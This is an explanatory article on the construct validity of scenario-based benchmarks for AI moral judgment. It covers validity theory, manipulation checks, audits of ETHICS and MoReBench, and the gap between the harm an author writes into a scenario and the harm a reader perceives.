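# Construct validity of scenario-based benchmarks for AI ethical judgment

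## Scenario tests of moral judgment and what validity means

In a scenario test of moral judgment, a person or a machine reads a short written situation and gives a verdict, such as "permissible", a choice between two actions, or a rating of how wrong someone's conduct was. Psychologists, who call these situations vignettes, give them to people. AI researchers now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A benchmark is a fixed set of such items with a scoring rule, so that different models can take the same test. Many moral benchmarks pair two versions of a scenario that differ in one feature, and treat the difference between the verdicts as a sign of how much that feature counts in the model's moral judgment. Whether that interpretation is justified is a question of validity, which psychologists were debating long before language models existed.

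### From an edited sentence to a claim about a model

In an invented pair of scenarios, a bicycle courier who is late with a delivery rides through a red light and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian sprains a wrist in the first version and loses the use of both legs in the second, and the wording is otherwise identical. After reading each version, a model rates how wrong it was to ride through the light, from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong). If the model answered 4 and then 6, and many such pairs produced similar gaps, a researcher would probably write that the model is sensitive to the severity of harm.

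That claim depends on five linked steps, starting with the text. The edit must change severity and nothing else that could matter. The courier pair may not meet this condition, because the second injury is permanent as well as grave, and the clause describing it is longer. Whether permanence is part of severity depends on how the author defined severity, and the author may never have written that definition down.

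Harm features include severity, intention, avoidability and the identity of the victim. The manipulated harm is the level of a feature that the author wrote into a scenario, and the perceived harm is the level that a reader reports after reading it. (For a model, "perceived" refers only to what the model reports and implies nothing about experience.) The two can differ. A reader who learns that the pedestrian will never walk again may conclude that the courier was going very fast, and blame him for the speed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which something similar happened with prices. When the researchers raised the price of a product from $5 to $8, the model inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and simulated demand for the product at first rose with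 its price. A model could likewise infer from a more serious injury that the courier was riding faster.

The third link, from perception to judgment, requires that perceived severity cause the change in the verdict. Other things can produce the same ratings. A model that raises its rating whenever a text mentions paralysis would also answer 4 and 6 here, but it would condemn a courier who rode safely past a man in a wheelchair too. Lin describes a real case of this kind from tests of whether models can track what other people know. LLaMA2-70B did poorly on most of these tests but beat both humans and GPT-4 at recognising social blunders. It rigidly tended to say that characters did not know the relevant fact, which was the right answer on that test. When the researchers added stories in which the character did know, the model failed to adjust.

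For a test to be valid, the recorded answers must also reflect the model's moral judgment. Oh and Demberg, cited by Lin, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to show, even though the labels had no moral relevance.

The last link is generalization. Scenarios about couriers and pedestrians cover only a small part of the subject, but the claim was about severity in general, which includes lost savings and public humiliation as well as broken bones. The claim was also about the model in general, so it has to hold across different wordings, questions and versions of the model.

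If any of these five links fails, the ratings can show a gap unrelated to severity or hide a gap that severity would have produced. If the ratings had both been 5, severity might not affect the model's judgment, the model might have classed both injuries as serious, or the scoring program might have misread an answer. A researcher who is 90 percent sure of each link, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 59 percent sure that all five hold (0.9 to the fifth power).

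### Constructs and the evidence for them

The image of a chain comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which made the term "construct validity" standard. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what test publishers should investigate before publication, and it had difficulty with personality tests. Researchers can validate a job aptitude test by comparing scores with later job performance, but they have no comparable standard for hostility or proneness to anxiety. The committee introduced construct validity for such attributes, and Cronbach and Meehl, who were both members, worked out the logic.

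They define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the scores as measures of that attribute. In their example, a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The figure needs no further defence as a statement about sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs much more support, because X might equally measure academic ambition. X also correlates .68 with an existing anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, as would be expected if it measured ambition. These results favour the anxiety interpretation over the ambition one.

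When such a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl warn, "any link in the chain may be wrong", and the fault may lie in the theory of anxiety as easily as in the test. They also hold that researchers validate an inference from a test, never the test itself. The courier scenarios might therefore support the inference that a model's ratings rise with the injury described, but not the inference that the model cares about suffering. The definition also refers to people. Lin points out that a change of respondent changes what a score could mean, so a scale with a long record among humans has to be validated again for a language model. A claim that a model's verdicts follow a regular pattern needs less evidence than a claim that the pattern arises as it does in humans.

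The first requirement is reliability, or consistency. A model's ratings are reliable if they stay the same when a scenario is repeated on another day or trivially reworded, and if several scenarios about severity give similar results. Random error limits every later result. If a score has a reliability of 0.40, its observed correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63. But reliability is easy to obtain from a language model, even when the model misreads the scenario. At a "temperature" of zero, the setting at which the program always picks the likeliest next word, repeated runs give nearly identical answers and repeat the same misreading. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods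 as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible.

Validity evidence comes in several kinds. Content evidence shows that the items systematically sample the situations the construct covers. A severity benchmark made up entirely of traffic accidents does this poorly. Convergent evidence shows that the benchmark agrees with other measures of the same construct. For example, if a model rates the graver of two accidents as more wrong, it should also award that victim more compensation, assuming the benchmark's definition of severity covers both judgments.

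People more easily forget the complement, discriminant evidence, which shows that a score does not agree too well with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from the 1930s on a test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with subtests of ordinary mental alertness at .29 to .48, so the data did not show social intelligence to be a separate ability. Cronbach and Meehl show how to use such correlations to set a lower bound on the irrelevant variation in a test's scores. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in its scores (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity.

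Campbell and Fiske also point out that every test combines a trait with a method, and that the method itself affects the scores. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while ratings of courtesy and a word-association measure of courtesy correlated .13. Children rated as courteous were also rated as honest mostly because the same classmates rated both traits on the same form. Two moral benchmarks that both use seven-point scales can likewise agree because they share a method. To separate the effects of trait and method, Campbell and Fiske call for at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

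Criterion evidence connects the score with relevant behavior outside the test. For a model, this might be what it does during a task when one available shortcut would injure someone. The criterion needs scrutiny too, because a sample of behavior can be as badly chosen as a set of scenarios.

These ideas entered machine learning largely through the debate on algorithmic fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that computer scientists habitually confuse a construct with whatever quantity they have data on. One of their examples is software that American health systems used to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. It predicted future costs and treated them as needs. Black patients had less access to care than others with the same needs, so they cost less, and in one such model only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. Even accurate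 cost predictions could therefore select the wrong patients. Jacobs and Wallach combined the older kinds of evidence in a list of seven aspects of construct validity, adding, among others, the consequences of using the scores, and insisted that validity is a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), in its section on measurement theory, applies their scheme to language models that grade other models' output.

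*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that when researchers apply the standard statistical models of human abilities to language model benchmark results, the "ability" they measure is often little more than the language model's size. If a severity score rises steadily from small models to large ones, researchers should suspect that it also mostly reflects size.

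### The validity of a measure and the validity of a manipulation

Most validity theory was developed for questionnaires, where different respondents answer the same items. In a contrast benchmark, the score is a difference between two versions of a text, so the edit is part of the instrument and the benchmark needs two kinds of validity.

A measure is valid if its score tracks the construct. On a strict view that Lin takes from Borsboom and colleagues, the attribute must really exist in whatever is being measured, and changes in it must cause changes in the score. A manipulation is valid if it changes the feature that the experimenter wants to change. *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (Chester and Lasko, 2020), which examined 348 manipulations, treats it as a requirement in its own right that an experimental treatment influence the psychological construct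 it targets.

In *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, Han and Lee (2024) use *X* for the condition that the researcher assigns, *T* for the psychological attribute that *X* should change, *M* for a separate measurement of that attribute, and *Y* for the outcome. In their example, one group watches a video that induces anxiety and another watches peaceful landscapes. The researcher then measures anxiety to see whether it differs between the groups. This is a manipulation check, and a thorough one also establishes that the video did not change something else, such as fear. In the courier pair, *X* is the injury the author wrote, *T* is the severity the reader perceives, *M* is the reader's rating of that severity, and *Y* is the verdict on the courier.

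The researcher hopes that *X* changes *T* and *T* changes *Y*. Han and Lee describe two ways the data can appear to support this when it is false. *X* may change *T* but affect *Y* only by some other route, or it may affect *Y* without changing *T* at all.

Some invented numbers illustrate the first of these. Human raters score the severity of the injury in the courier scenarios at 2.0 in the first version and 6.5 in the second, so the edit changed severity as intended. But they also score the courier's recklessness at 3.0 in the first version and 5.0 in the second. The edit therefore lacks specificity, which means changing only the intended feature. Recklessness is now a confound because it changed together with severity and could explain the rise in the verdict from 4 to 6. The two verdicts alone are not enough to determine how much of the rise is due to each feature.

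Either sort of validity can be present without the other. The verdicts may record a model's judgments accurately while the edit changes the wrong thing, so the benchmark measures sensitivity to recklessness instead of what it was meant to measure. Or the edit may change exactly what it should while the model simply picks whichever option comes last. A check with human raters does not establish how the model interpreted the text, so the model needs a separate check.

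### What benchmark authors do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far the builders of language-model benchmarks attend to construct validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those 522, kept 445 and answered a list of questions about each.

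The articles were weakest on statistics, with only 16.0 percent using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a serious omission for a contrast benchmark. Suppose one model shows an average gap of 2.0 points over 50 scenario pairs and another shows a gap of 1.7, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 across pairs. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between the models is 0.3. The first model's apparent lead is exactly one standard error, which is too small to justify ranking the models.

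Bean and colleagues recorded which sampling method each article used, but not whether the article defended that choice. In 12.3 percent of the articles, all the items came from readily available datasets. Another 55.2 percent at least partly defined a space of possible tasks and deliberately chose items from it, and 17.1 percent drew some items at random.

Of the reviewed articles, 53.4 percent offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid. That figure is generous, because the reviewers also counted articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. It is also a little uncertain, because chance-corrected agreement was moderate, averaging .524 on the 46 articles that two reviewers coded. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and moral scenarios make up at most a small part of it, since alignment in general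 accounted for 8.1 percent. The list of questions has no item on whether an edit changed what its author intended, which is understandable because most benchmarks edit nothing. As a result, the review does not show how often builders of contrast benchmarks run a manipulation check.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but Bean and colleagues classed 47.8 percent of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. They point out that alignment benchmarks often have this problem, and give "harmlessness" as an example.

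## Stating what the score is supposed to measure

Benchmark authors often describe what they measure with a broad term such as "ethics", "moral identity" or "moral competence". Such a term could stand for at least four different claims about a model: that it predicts what people would say, has a certain profile of values, gives verdicts that conform to a moral theory, or finds the morally relevant features of a situation and weighs them sensibly. Each claim needs its own standard for a correct answer, and a result can refute one claim without refuting the others.

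### Four claims behind one number

In the courier example, the model's ratings were 4 for the sprained wrist and 6 for the graver injury. If the benchmark is supposed to measure how well the model predicts human verdicts, the correct answer is whatever a specified group of people say about the same two texts. If a sample of British adults gave average ratings of 4.1 and 5.0, the model exaggerated the difference. When people disagree, the correct answer includes how they split. If 60 percent call an act permissible, a model that always gives the majority verdict matches the majority labels perfectly but misses the disagreement. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an undated overview from a research group at the Australian National University, describes a failure of this kind. Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars, and GPT-4's preferences scored above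 0.9 on a measure where people's scored about 0.6. This is evidence that GPT-4 predicts human verdicts poorly, but it does not show that GPT-4's own values are incoherent.

A profile of the model's values has no outside answer key. It is correct if it describes the model accurately, and a gap of two points between the courier ratings is no better or worse than a gap of zero. Unstable answers count against the profile's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues, in a study that MINT Lab summarises, gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models preferred truth to loyalty in about 93 percent of cases, but even the best ones gave the same answer only 60 to 80 percent of the time when a dilemma was reworded. Authors also tend to move from describing values to grading them. *MoralBench* (2024) sets out to evaluate the "moral identity" of models, then reports that some models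 score high on one part but struggle on the other, and takes this as a sign of shallow moral understanding. By then the claim is about competence, since an identity can't be high or low.

For conformity to a moral theory, the correct answer is whatever the theory implies about the case, and someone who knows the theory has to work it out. Public opinion is irrelevant. On a theory that judges people only by the risks they knowingly take, the courier acted equally wrongly in both versions, so the correct gap is zero. A direct test is to give the model a policy and check whether its verdicts follow from it. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rao and colleagues did this and found logical inconsistencies when the policy conflicted with Western values.

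The most ambitious claim is that the score measures competence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides competence into five abilities: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, attaching moral reasons to them, combining them into a coherent judgment, and recognising when information is missing. Several verdicts on the courier may be defensible, so the correct answer is a range of verdicts together with adequate grounds for them. The claim is weakened if an irrelevant detail changes the verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Irrelevant noise changed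 how many features eight models listed, but had much less effect on the moral content of the lists. The two results are compatible, because a model may list the right features and still base its verdict on something else.

The word "competence" needs a definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if only agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others can be morally competent, no current language model is. An author can use a weaker definition, but readers need to know which one.

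### What an audit of ETHICS found

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It is outdated as a test of current models, but it is probably still the most cited dataset of its kind, and it illustrates the problems that unclear constructs cause. It has five parts. Three are named after moral theories: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences for well-being; and virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting. The other two cover justice and commonsense morality. According to Clausen and colleagues, English-speaking crowdworkers from North America and Great Britain produced material for all five parts, and the commonsense morality part also drew on Reddit.

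Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, describe Hendrycks and colleagues' rationale as being that understanding moral theory is key to "encouraging some form of 'good' behavior in systems". The idea is reasonable, since a system can hardly act on considerations it cannot recognise. There is also some evidence for a version of it. MINT Lab reports that in a later project by Hendrycks and others that used ETHICS, steering an agent through text-based games with a model of commonsense morality reduced its immoral behavior by 39 percent without hurting its play. Because that result concerns commonsense morality, it gives little support to the parts of ETHICS named after moral theories, which are the parts Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin examined.

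They first object that those parts do not distinguish between the theories. The deontology items test whether a model can apply rules, but rule utilitarians also follow rules. Unlike deontologists, rule utilitarians choose the rules that have the best consequences, and no item tests that choice. The virtue items ask the model to identify character traits, which every serious moral theory can do. The utilitarianism items ask which of two situations is more pleasant, but only hedonistic utilitarians think that pleasure and pain are all that matters.

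For the numerical part of the audit, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin drew 100 prompts at random from each of the three theory parts and relabelled them. Their most common findings came from two of the three samples.

| Problem | Part of ETHICS | Share of sample | Plausible range for the whole part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label differs from the crowdworkers' label | Utilitarianism (pairs) | 19% | 13–28% |
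| Too little context to answer correctly | Utilitarianism | 17% | 11–26% |
| Too little context to answer correctly | Deontology | 8% | 4–15% |
| Physical impossibility alone gives the answer | Deontology | 18% | 12–27% |

The ranges are 95 percent Wilson intervals, which account for sampling error in a sample of 100 but not for mistakes by the auditors. The percentages can't be added together because one prompt can have several problems.

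How to interpret the 19 percent of pairs that the auditors dispute depends on what ETHICS is supposed to measure. If it measures agreement with crowdworkers, their labels are correct by definition. If it measures the ability to apply utilitarianism, and the auditors are right about every disputed pair, then a model with perfect understanding would score about 81 percent. To score higher, a model would have to reproduce the crowdworkers' mistakes. The auditors consider their labels more expert because they trained as academic philosophers. That training is a good reason to trust them on what a theory implies, but a weaker reason to trust them on which of two ordinary situations is more pleasant. Their paper also does not report how often the two of them agreed with each other.

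The prompts whose answers depend on a physical impossibility are a clearer defect. In an invented example, a man says he need not feed his neighbour's cat because the cat lives on sunlight. A model can reject this excuse without knowing anything about duties. If every item had two possible answers, a model with no moral knowledge that answered all such prompts correctly and guessed on the rest would score 59 percent (the 18 percent that are such prompts, plus half of the other 82), against 50 percent for pure guessing.

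### What later datasets inherited

Many newer benchmarks contain parts of ETHICS. Clausen and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets for assessing moral judgment and traced the "vast majority" to ETHICS, Scruples or Social-Chem-101, which all rely mainly on Reddit posts and crowdsourcing. "Vast majority" is a little strong, because their own table shows derivation links for only 27 of the 45. Nine later datasets build on ETHICS, including MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and the 2024 safety benchmarks TrustLLM and SafetyBench. Any wrong labels or missing context in the borrowed items carry over, usually under a new dataset name that makes their origin harder to see.

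Translation can make the problem worse. OpenAI had MMLU translated into other languages in 2024, and Clausen and colleagues point out that its moral items still cover only the moral standards of the United States in 2020. Those standards are a fairly good construct in English, since they are tied to a specific population and date. In another language, the same items measure knowledge of American opinion, but readers could easily mistake the results for a measure of moral judgment in that language's culture. Global-MMLU (2025) then took 10 of its 14 human-translated languages from OpenAI's version.

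Nine of the 45 datasets name a moral theory without giving a minimal definition, and eight more specify no theoretical basis. Clausen and colleagues also find that many authors collect labels that do not suit their claim. Labels from ordinary people, preferably from a representative survey, suit a comparison between models and people. If the claim is about following a moral theory, the labels should come from scholars, or from a language model with careful checks. ETHICS, for example, makes a claim about moral theories but uses labels from crowdworkers.

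Clausen and colleagues prefer to measure consistency and certainty because some forms of these need no moral ground truth. Semantic consistency, for instance, is reliability across paraphrases, so a model that calls every act wrong is perfectly consistent in this sense.

### Whose values the answer key contains

According to Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, LaCroix and Luccioni argued in a 2022 paper that an ethical benchmark makes sense only relative to a stated set of values and contexts. A benchmark compares answers with a key. People who check an arithmetic key carefully will arrive at the same one, but two people who agree on every fact of a moral case can still want different keys because they hold different values. A score of 85 percent on moral scenarios therefore has no definite meaning until the benchmark's author states whose values determined the key and for what situations.

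In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) object to avoiding the choice by taking the majority of many people's labels. They argue that different ways of combining judgments give different results, that there is no neutral way to choose among them, and that the combined judgments may well contradict one another. In an invented case that shows how such a contradiction can arise, three raters all accept that the courier did something gravely wrong only if the injury was severe and he could have foreseen it.

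| Rater | Was the injury severe? | Could he have foreseen it? | Was the act gravely wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that reasoned correctly from those conditions would lose a point.

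A test built from clear moral cases arguably needs no statement of values, because people of every outlook agree about them. Snoswell and colleagues call moral ground truth unattainable but make an exception for extreme cases, and a model that approves of torturing strangers for fun has failed on almost any view. A test of clear cases can catch a model like that, but it is much less useful for comparing models that pass. In a study by Scherrer and colleagues that MINT Lab describes, most models already chose the commonsense action in unambiguous scenarios.

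The reply also does little to justify a severity benchmark. Nearly everyone agrees that losing the use of both legs is worse than spraining a wrist. But they disagree about whether the courier acted more wrongly when he caused the worse injury, because he took the same risk both times and luck determined the injury. The benchmark asks about the courier's wrongdoing. Even broad agreement is agreement within some population, which the author still has to specify. Broad agreement on clear cases is therefore enough to show that a model avoids outrageous verdicts, but it cannot settle how much weight severity should have.

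### Imitation, many considerations and plural standards

Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities discuss the competence claim in "A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (*Nature*, 2026). According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author Joshua May's university, their central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence.

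*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem," in which a model may reproduce the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. Models have been trained on the standard test questions, the answers and the commentary on both. Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that models have not seen, written to keep them from guessing what the questioner wants. UAB Reporter mentions one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Famous dilemmas make poor items for a severity benchmark because a model may have learned the usual verdict on a runaway trolley without giving any weight to the number of people on the track.

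Haas and colleagues call another obstacle moral multidimensionality. Whether an act is wrong depends on many interacting considerations, while other facts are irrelevant. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They propose varying a range of relevant and irrelevant details in each question. A contrast benchmark already varies relevant details. But if it varies only the severity of the injury, it cannot distinguish a model that responds to severity from one that responds to any change in the text. Adding a version in which only the weekday changes is an easy way to tell them apart.

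The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and between fields such as medicine and business, so no single answer key suits them all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* stresses that a model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable standpoint of its own. According to UAB Reporter, the researchers suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures, and they do not think a clever test can solve the problem. Benchmark authors with fewer resources can at least name the standard they use and state whether the prompt told the model to apply it.

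### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

If moral competence depends on the reasons behind a verdict, a score based only on verdicts will miss much of it. Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard. Twenty-seven assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, but none tested whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

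They argue against scoring verdicts alone because, when careful people disagree about a case, matching or missing the answer key does not show how well a model reasoned. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. They also object that nearly every scenario presents the relevant facts already selected, so the model has little need to identify them itself. Kilov and colleagues tested this objection by mixing the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and several models then did worse than people.

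According to Snoswell and colleagues, about a third of the papers evaluate moral sensitivity, the ability to identify which facts of a case matter. They criticize some of these papers for inferring it only from how verdicts change when the scenario changes, a criticism that applies directly to contrast benchmarks. A changed verdict alone does not show that the model identified severity as a reason, and a model can write a good paragraph about severity that had no effect on its rating. A benchmark meant to measure competence therefore needs evidence from both verdicts and explanations, but verdicts are enough to measure whether a fact influences the model's judgment if each edit changes only that fact.

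Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present *MoReBench* as a test of procedural and pluralistic moral reasoning, meaning that it scores how a model reasons and allows for more than one defensible conclusion. It has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria written by experts. Each criterion describes something a good analysis should do or a fault it should avoid, and is weighted by importance. A second language model decides, yes or no, whether the response meets each criterion. In a simplified case with criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 points, a response that met the first and last would score 4 out of 6, or 67 percent. MINT Lab reports that models averaged 77.5 percent on the criteria for avoiding harm and 41.5 percent on those for logical reasoning.

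Rubrics also have validity problems. Zhu and Lazar checked 11,450 of MoReBench's criteria against the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include and should not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 percent of them broke the rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that much of the models' apparent weakness came from how people had written the criteria.

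The rise on its own is weak evidence for that conclusion, because broader criteria are easier to meet. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either both are nearly equally good at this kind of moral analysis, or the new rubric is too easy to separate them. Zhu and Lazar have better evidence from another comparison, in which they paired human-written criteria with model-written criteria that made the same or a closely related point, and scored both on the same responses. The responses met the human version 81.4 percent of the time and the model version 89.4 percent. In the closest pairs, the human version typically required more, such as that the response be "honest" about the point as well as mention it. So wording alone can move a score by several points. Zhu and Lazar also note that without human analyses of the same cases,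 nobody can say whether a score of 60 is good or bad.

### A construct statement for severity

A construct statement is a short text, written before the scenarios, that defines what a score will mean. For "sensitivity to severity of harm", the author first has to choose among the four claims. A contrast in verdicts most directly supports a claim about the model's profile of values, namely how much severity counts in its judgments. A claim about how much severity ought to count would also require human ratings, a moral theory or a set of expert criteria. The statement below makes the more modest claim, about the model's profile. Its numbers are illustrative, and another author could defend different ones if they were fixed in advance.

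> Sensitivity to severity of harm is the degree to which a model rates an act as more wrong because it takes the resulting physical injury to be more serious. Seriousness covers pain, loss of function and duration, so a permanent injury counts as more severe than a temporary one, but it does not cover the number of victims, the agent's intention or the risk the agent could have foreseen. The claim covers one named version of a model, reading English scenarios in which one adult accidentally injures another in traffic, at work, in sport or at home. It does not cover financial loss, humiliation, deliberate violence or what the model does when it can act. A larger effect is not a better score. If the claim is true, then across four levels of injury, with intention and foreseeable risk held constant, the average rating of wrongness on a seven-point scale should never fall from one level to the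 next, and should rise by at least 0.5 points from the lowest to the highest. The rise should appear in all four settings and under different wordings, but not when the text mentions a grave injury that the agent did not cause, or when only the day of the week changes. The claim is false if the model reports that the injuries differ in seriousness as intended, but the 95 percent interval for the rise in its ratings lies wholly below 0.5. It is also false if the rise disappears once the model rates the agent as equally reckless in every version, or if injuries the agent did not cause raise the ratings just as much. If the interval includes 0.5, the result is inconclusive. If the model does not report a difference between the injuries, the scenarios have failed and the claim remains untested.

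## How the harm written into a scenario differs from the harm a reader perceives

The construct statement defines sensitivity to severity by how serious the model judges an injury to be, but a scenario's author controls only its wording. A story written to contain no harm showed psychologists how much the harm readers perceive can differ from the harm in the text.

### A harmless story that readers did not believe

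In 2000 the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students about a story in which Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who are both at college, decide to have sex while travelling together in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, decide not to repeat it and keep it secret, and it makes them feel closer. When students objected, the interviewers mainly pointed out that nobody had come to harm. Only 20 percent approved of the siblings' decision at the start and 32 percent at the end. Many of the others eventually said that they could not explain why it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". They took it as a sign that moral judgments arise from quick feelings such as disgust, and that the reasons come later.

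Their conclusion holds only if the students accepted the story as harmless. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, checked whether students do. The researchers gave the story to 24 undergraduates and asked how believable four statements about the siblings were, without asking for a moral verdict.

| Statement | Average believability (0–100) | 95 percent interval |
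|---|---|---|
| They will keep it secret | 83 | 72–94 |
| They will not do it again | 37 | 26–48 |
| It will not harm their relationship | 25 | 12–38 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 | 9–31 |

Every student gave at least one of the statements a rating of 40 or less.

Royzman and colleagues ran a second study to test whether the interviewer's arguments remove such doubts, as a defender of Haidt could argue. They interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer reminded 19 of the 21 about the siblings' precautions and told them to take it as given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict. The average number of reasons they offered fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded. But when the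 interviewer asked what they were able to believe, all 21 rejected the idea that there would be no bad consequences, and 19 rejected the idea that the relationship would be unaffected. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, all 17 admitted that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

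So the interviewer's argument changed what the students were willing to say but had little effect on what they believed. An author who adds "assume that nobody was harmed" to a scenario may get the same result, with readers following the instruction in their explanations but not in their verdicts.

In the third study, 53 students judged the story in one survey. Four weeks later, they reported whether they believed it was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody. Only 14 believed both that the siblings were unharmed and that harmless acts are acceptable. Four of those 14 had disapproved of what the siblings did. One explained that he had only meant that society disapproves, two revised an answer when they saw the inconsistency, and one kept both answers. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2 percent,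 compared with 68 percent in Haidt's interviews.

The 2 percent figure comes from only 53 students, so its 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0.3 to 10 percent. The 53 also include everyone who saw harm or thought harmless acts could be wrong, and this definition excludes them from being dumbfounded. Among the remaining 14, the rate was 7 percent. All three samples were small groups of students in psychology courses. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes that also questions the reliability of Haidt's unpublished study, cites evidence that burdening people's working memory makes dumbfounding more common without changing their verdicts. Some dumbfounding may therefore be real. For scenario tests, the true rate matters less than the disbelief, which appeared in all three samples.

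This kind of disbelief is common. Royzman and colleagues cite reading experiments by Ferguson and Sanford in which people had trouble with a cat eating carrots, even in a story set in a world where cats are vegetarians. In an older experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, people read case histories suggesting that risk-taking makes someone a better or a worse firefighter. They kept most of that belief even after the researchers told them the evidence was worthless.

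If a benchmark coded the siblings' story as harmless, a model that condemned them would appear to condemn a harmless act, even if it expected the secret to damage both their lives. The courier scenarios would have the same problem if the author added a version in which the pedestrian was hit at full speed but unhurt. Language models may accept such stipulations more or less readily than people do. Royzman and colleagues studied only people, so the author has to ask the model whether it expects harm.

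### When the verdict raises the perceived harm

Royzman's third study leaves the direction of influence open. Students who doubted that the relationship would be unaffected were much more likely to disapprove (the correlation was .60), and disgust no longer predicted the verdict once the analysis controlled for this doubt. This fits the view that expected harm produced the disapproval, but the students gave their verdicts four weeks before they stated their beliefs, so the disapproval could equally have produced the expectation of harm. The first study is better on this point because it did not ask for a verdict, although readers could have reached one anyway.

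Royzman and colleagues concede that many students may have based their predictions that the siblings would suffer partly on their verdicts. This isn't a problem for their purposes, since a person who sincerely expects harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever the expectation came from. But the source of the expectation matters for a severity benchmark, which rests on the claim that perceived severity causes the verdict.

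The theory of dyadic morality, developed by Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and others, predicts that perceived harm and moral judgment influence each other. The dyad consists of an agent who intends something and a patient who suffers from it. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) criticised an early version as a productive oversimplification and regarded the suffering patient as its newer part. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray explain that people compare a norm-breaking act with a mental template of harm and condemn it more strongly the closer the match. People who see a wrong without a victim also tend to supply the victim, which the theory's supporters call dyadic completion.

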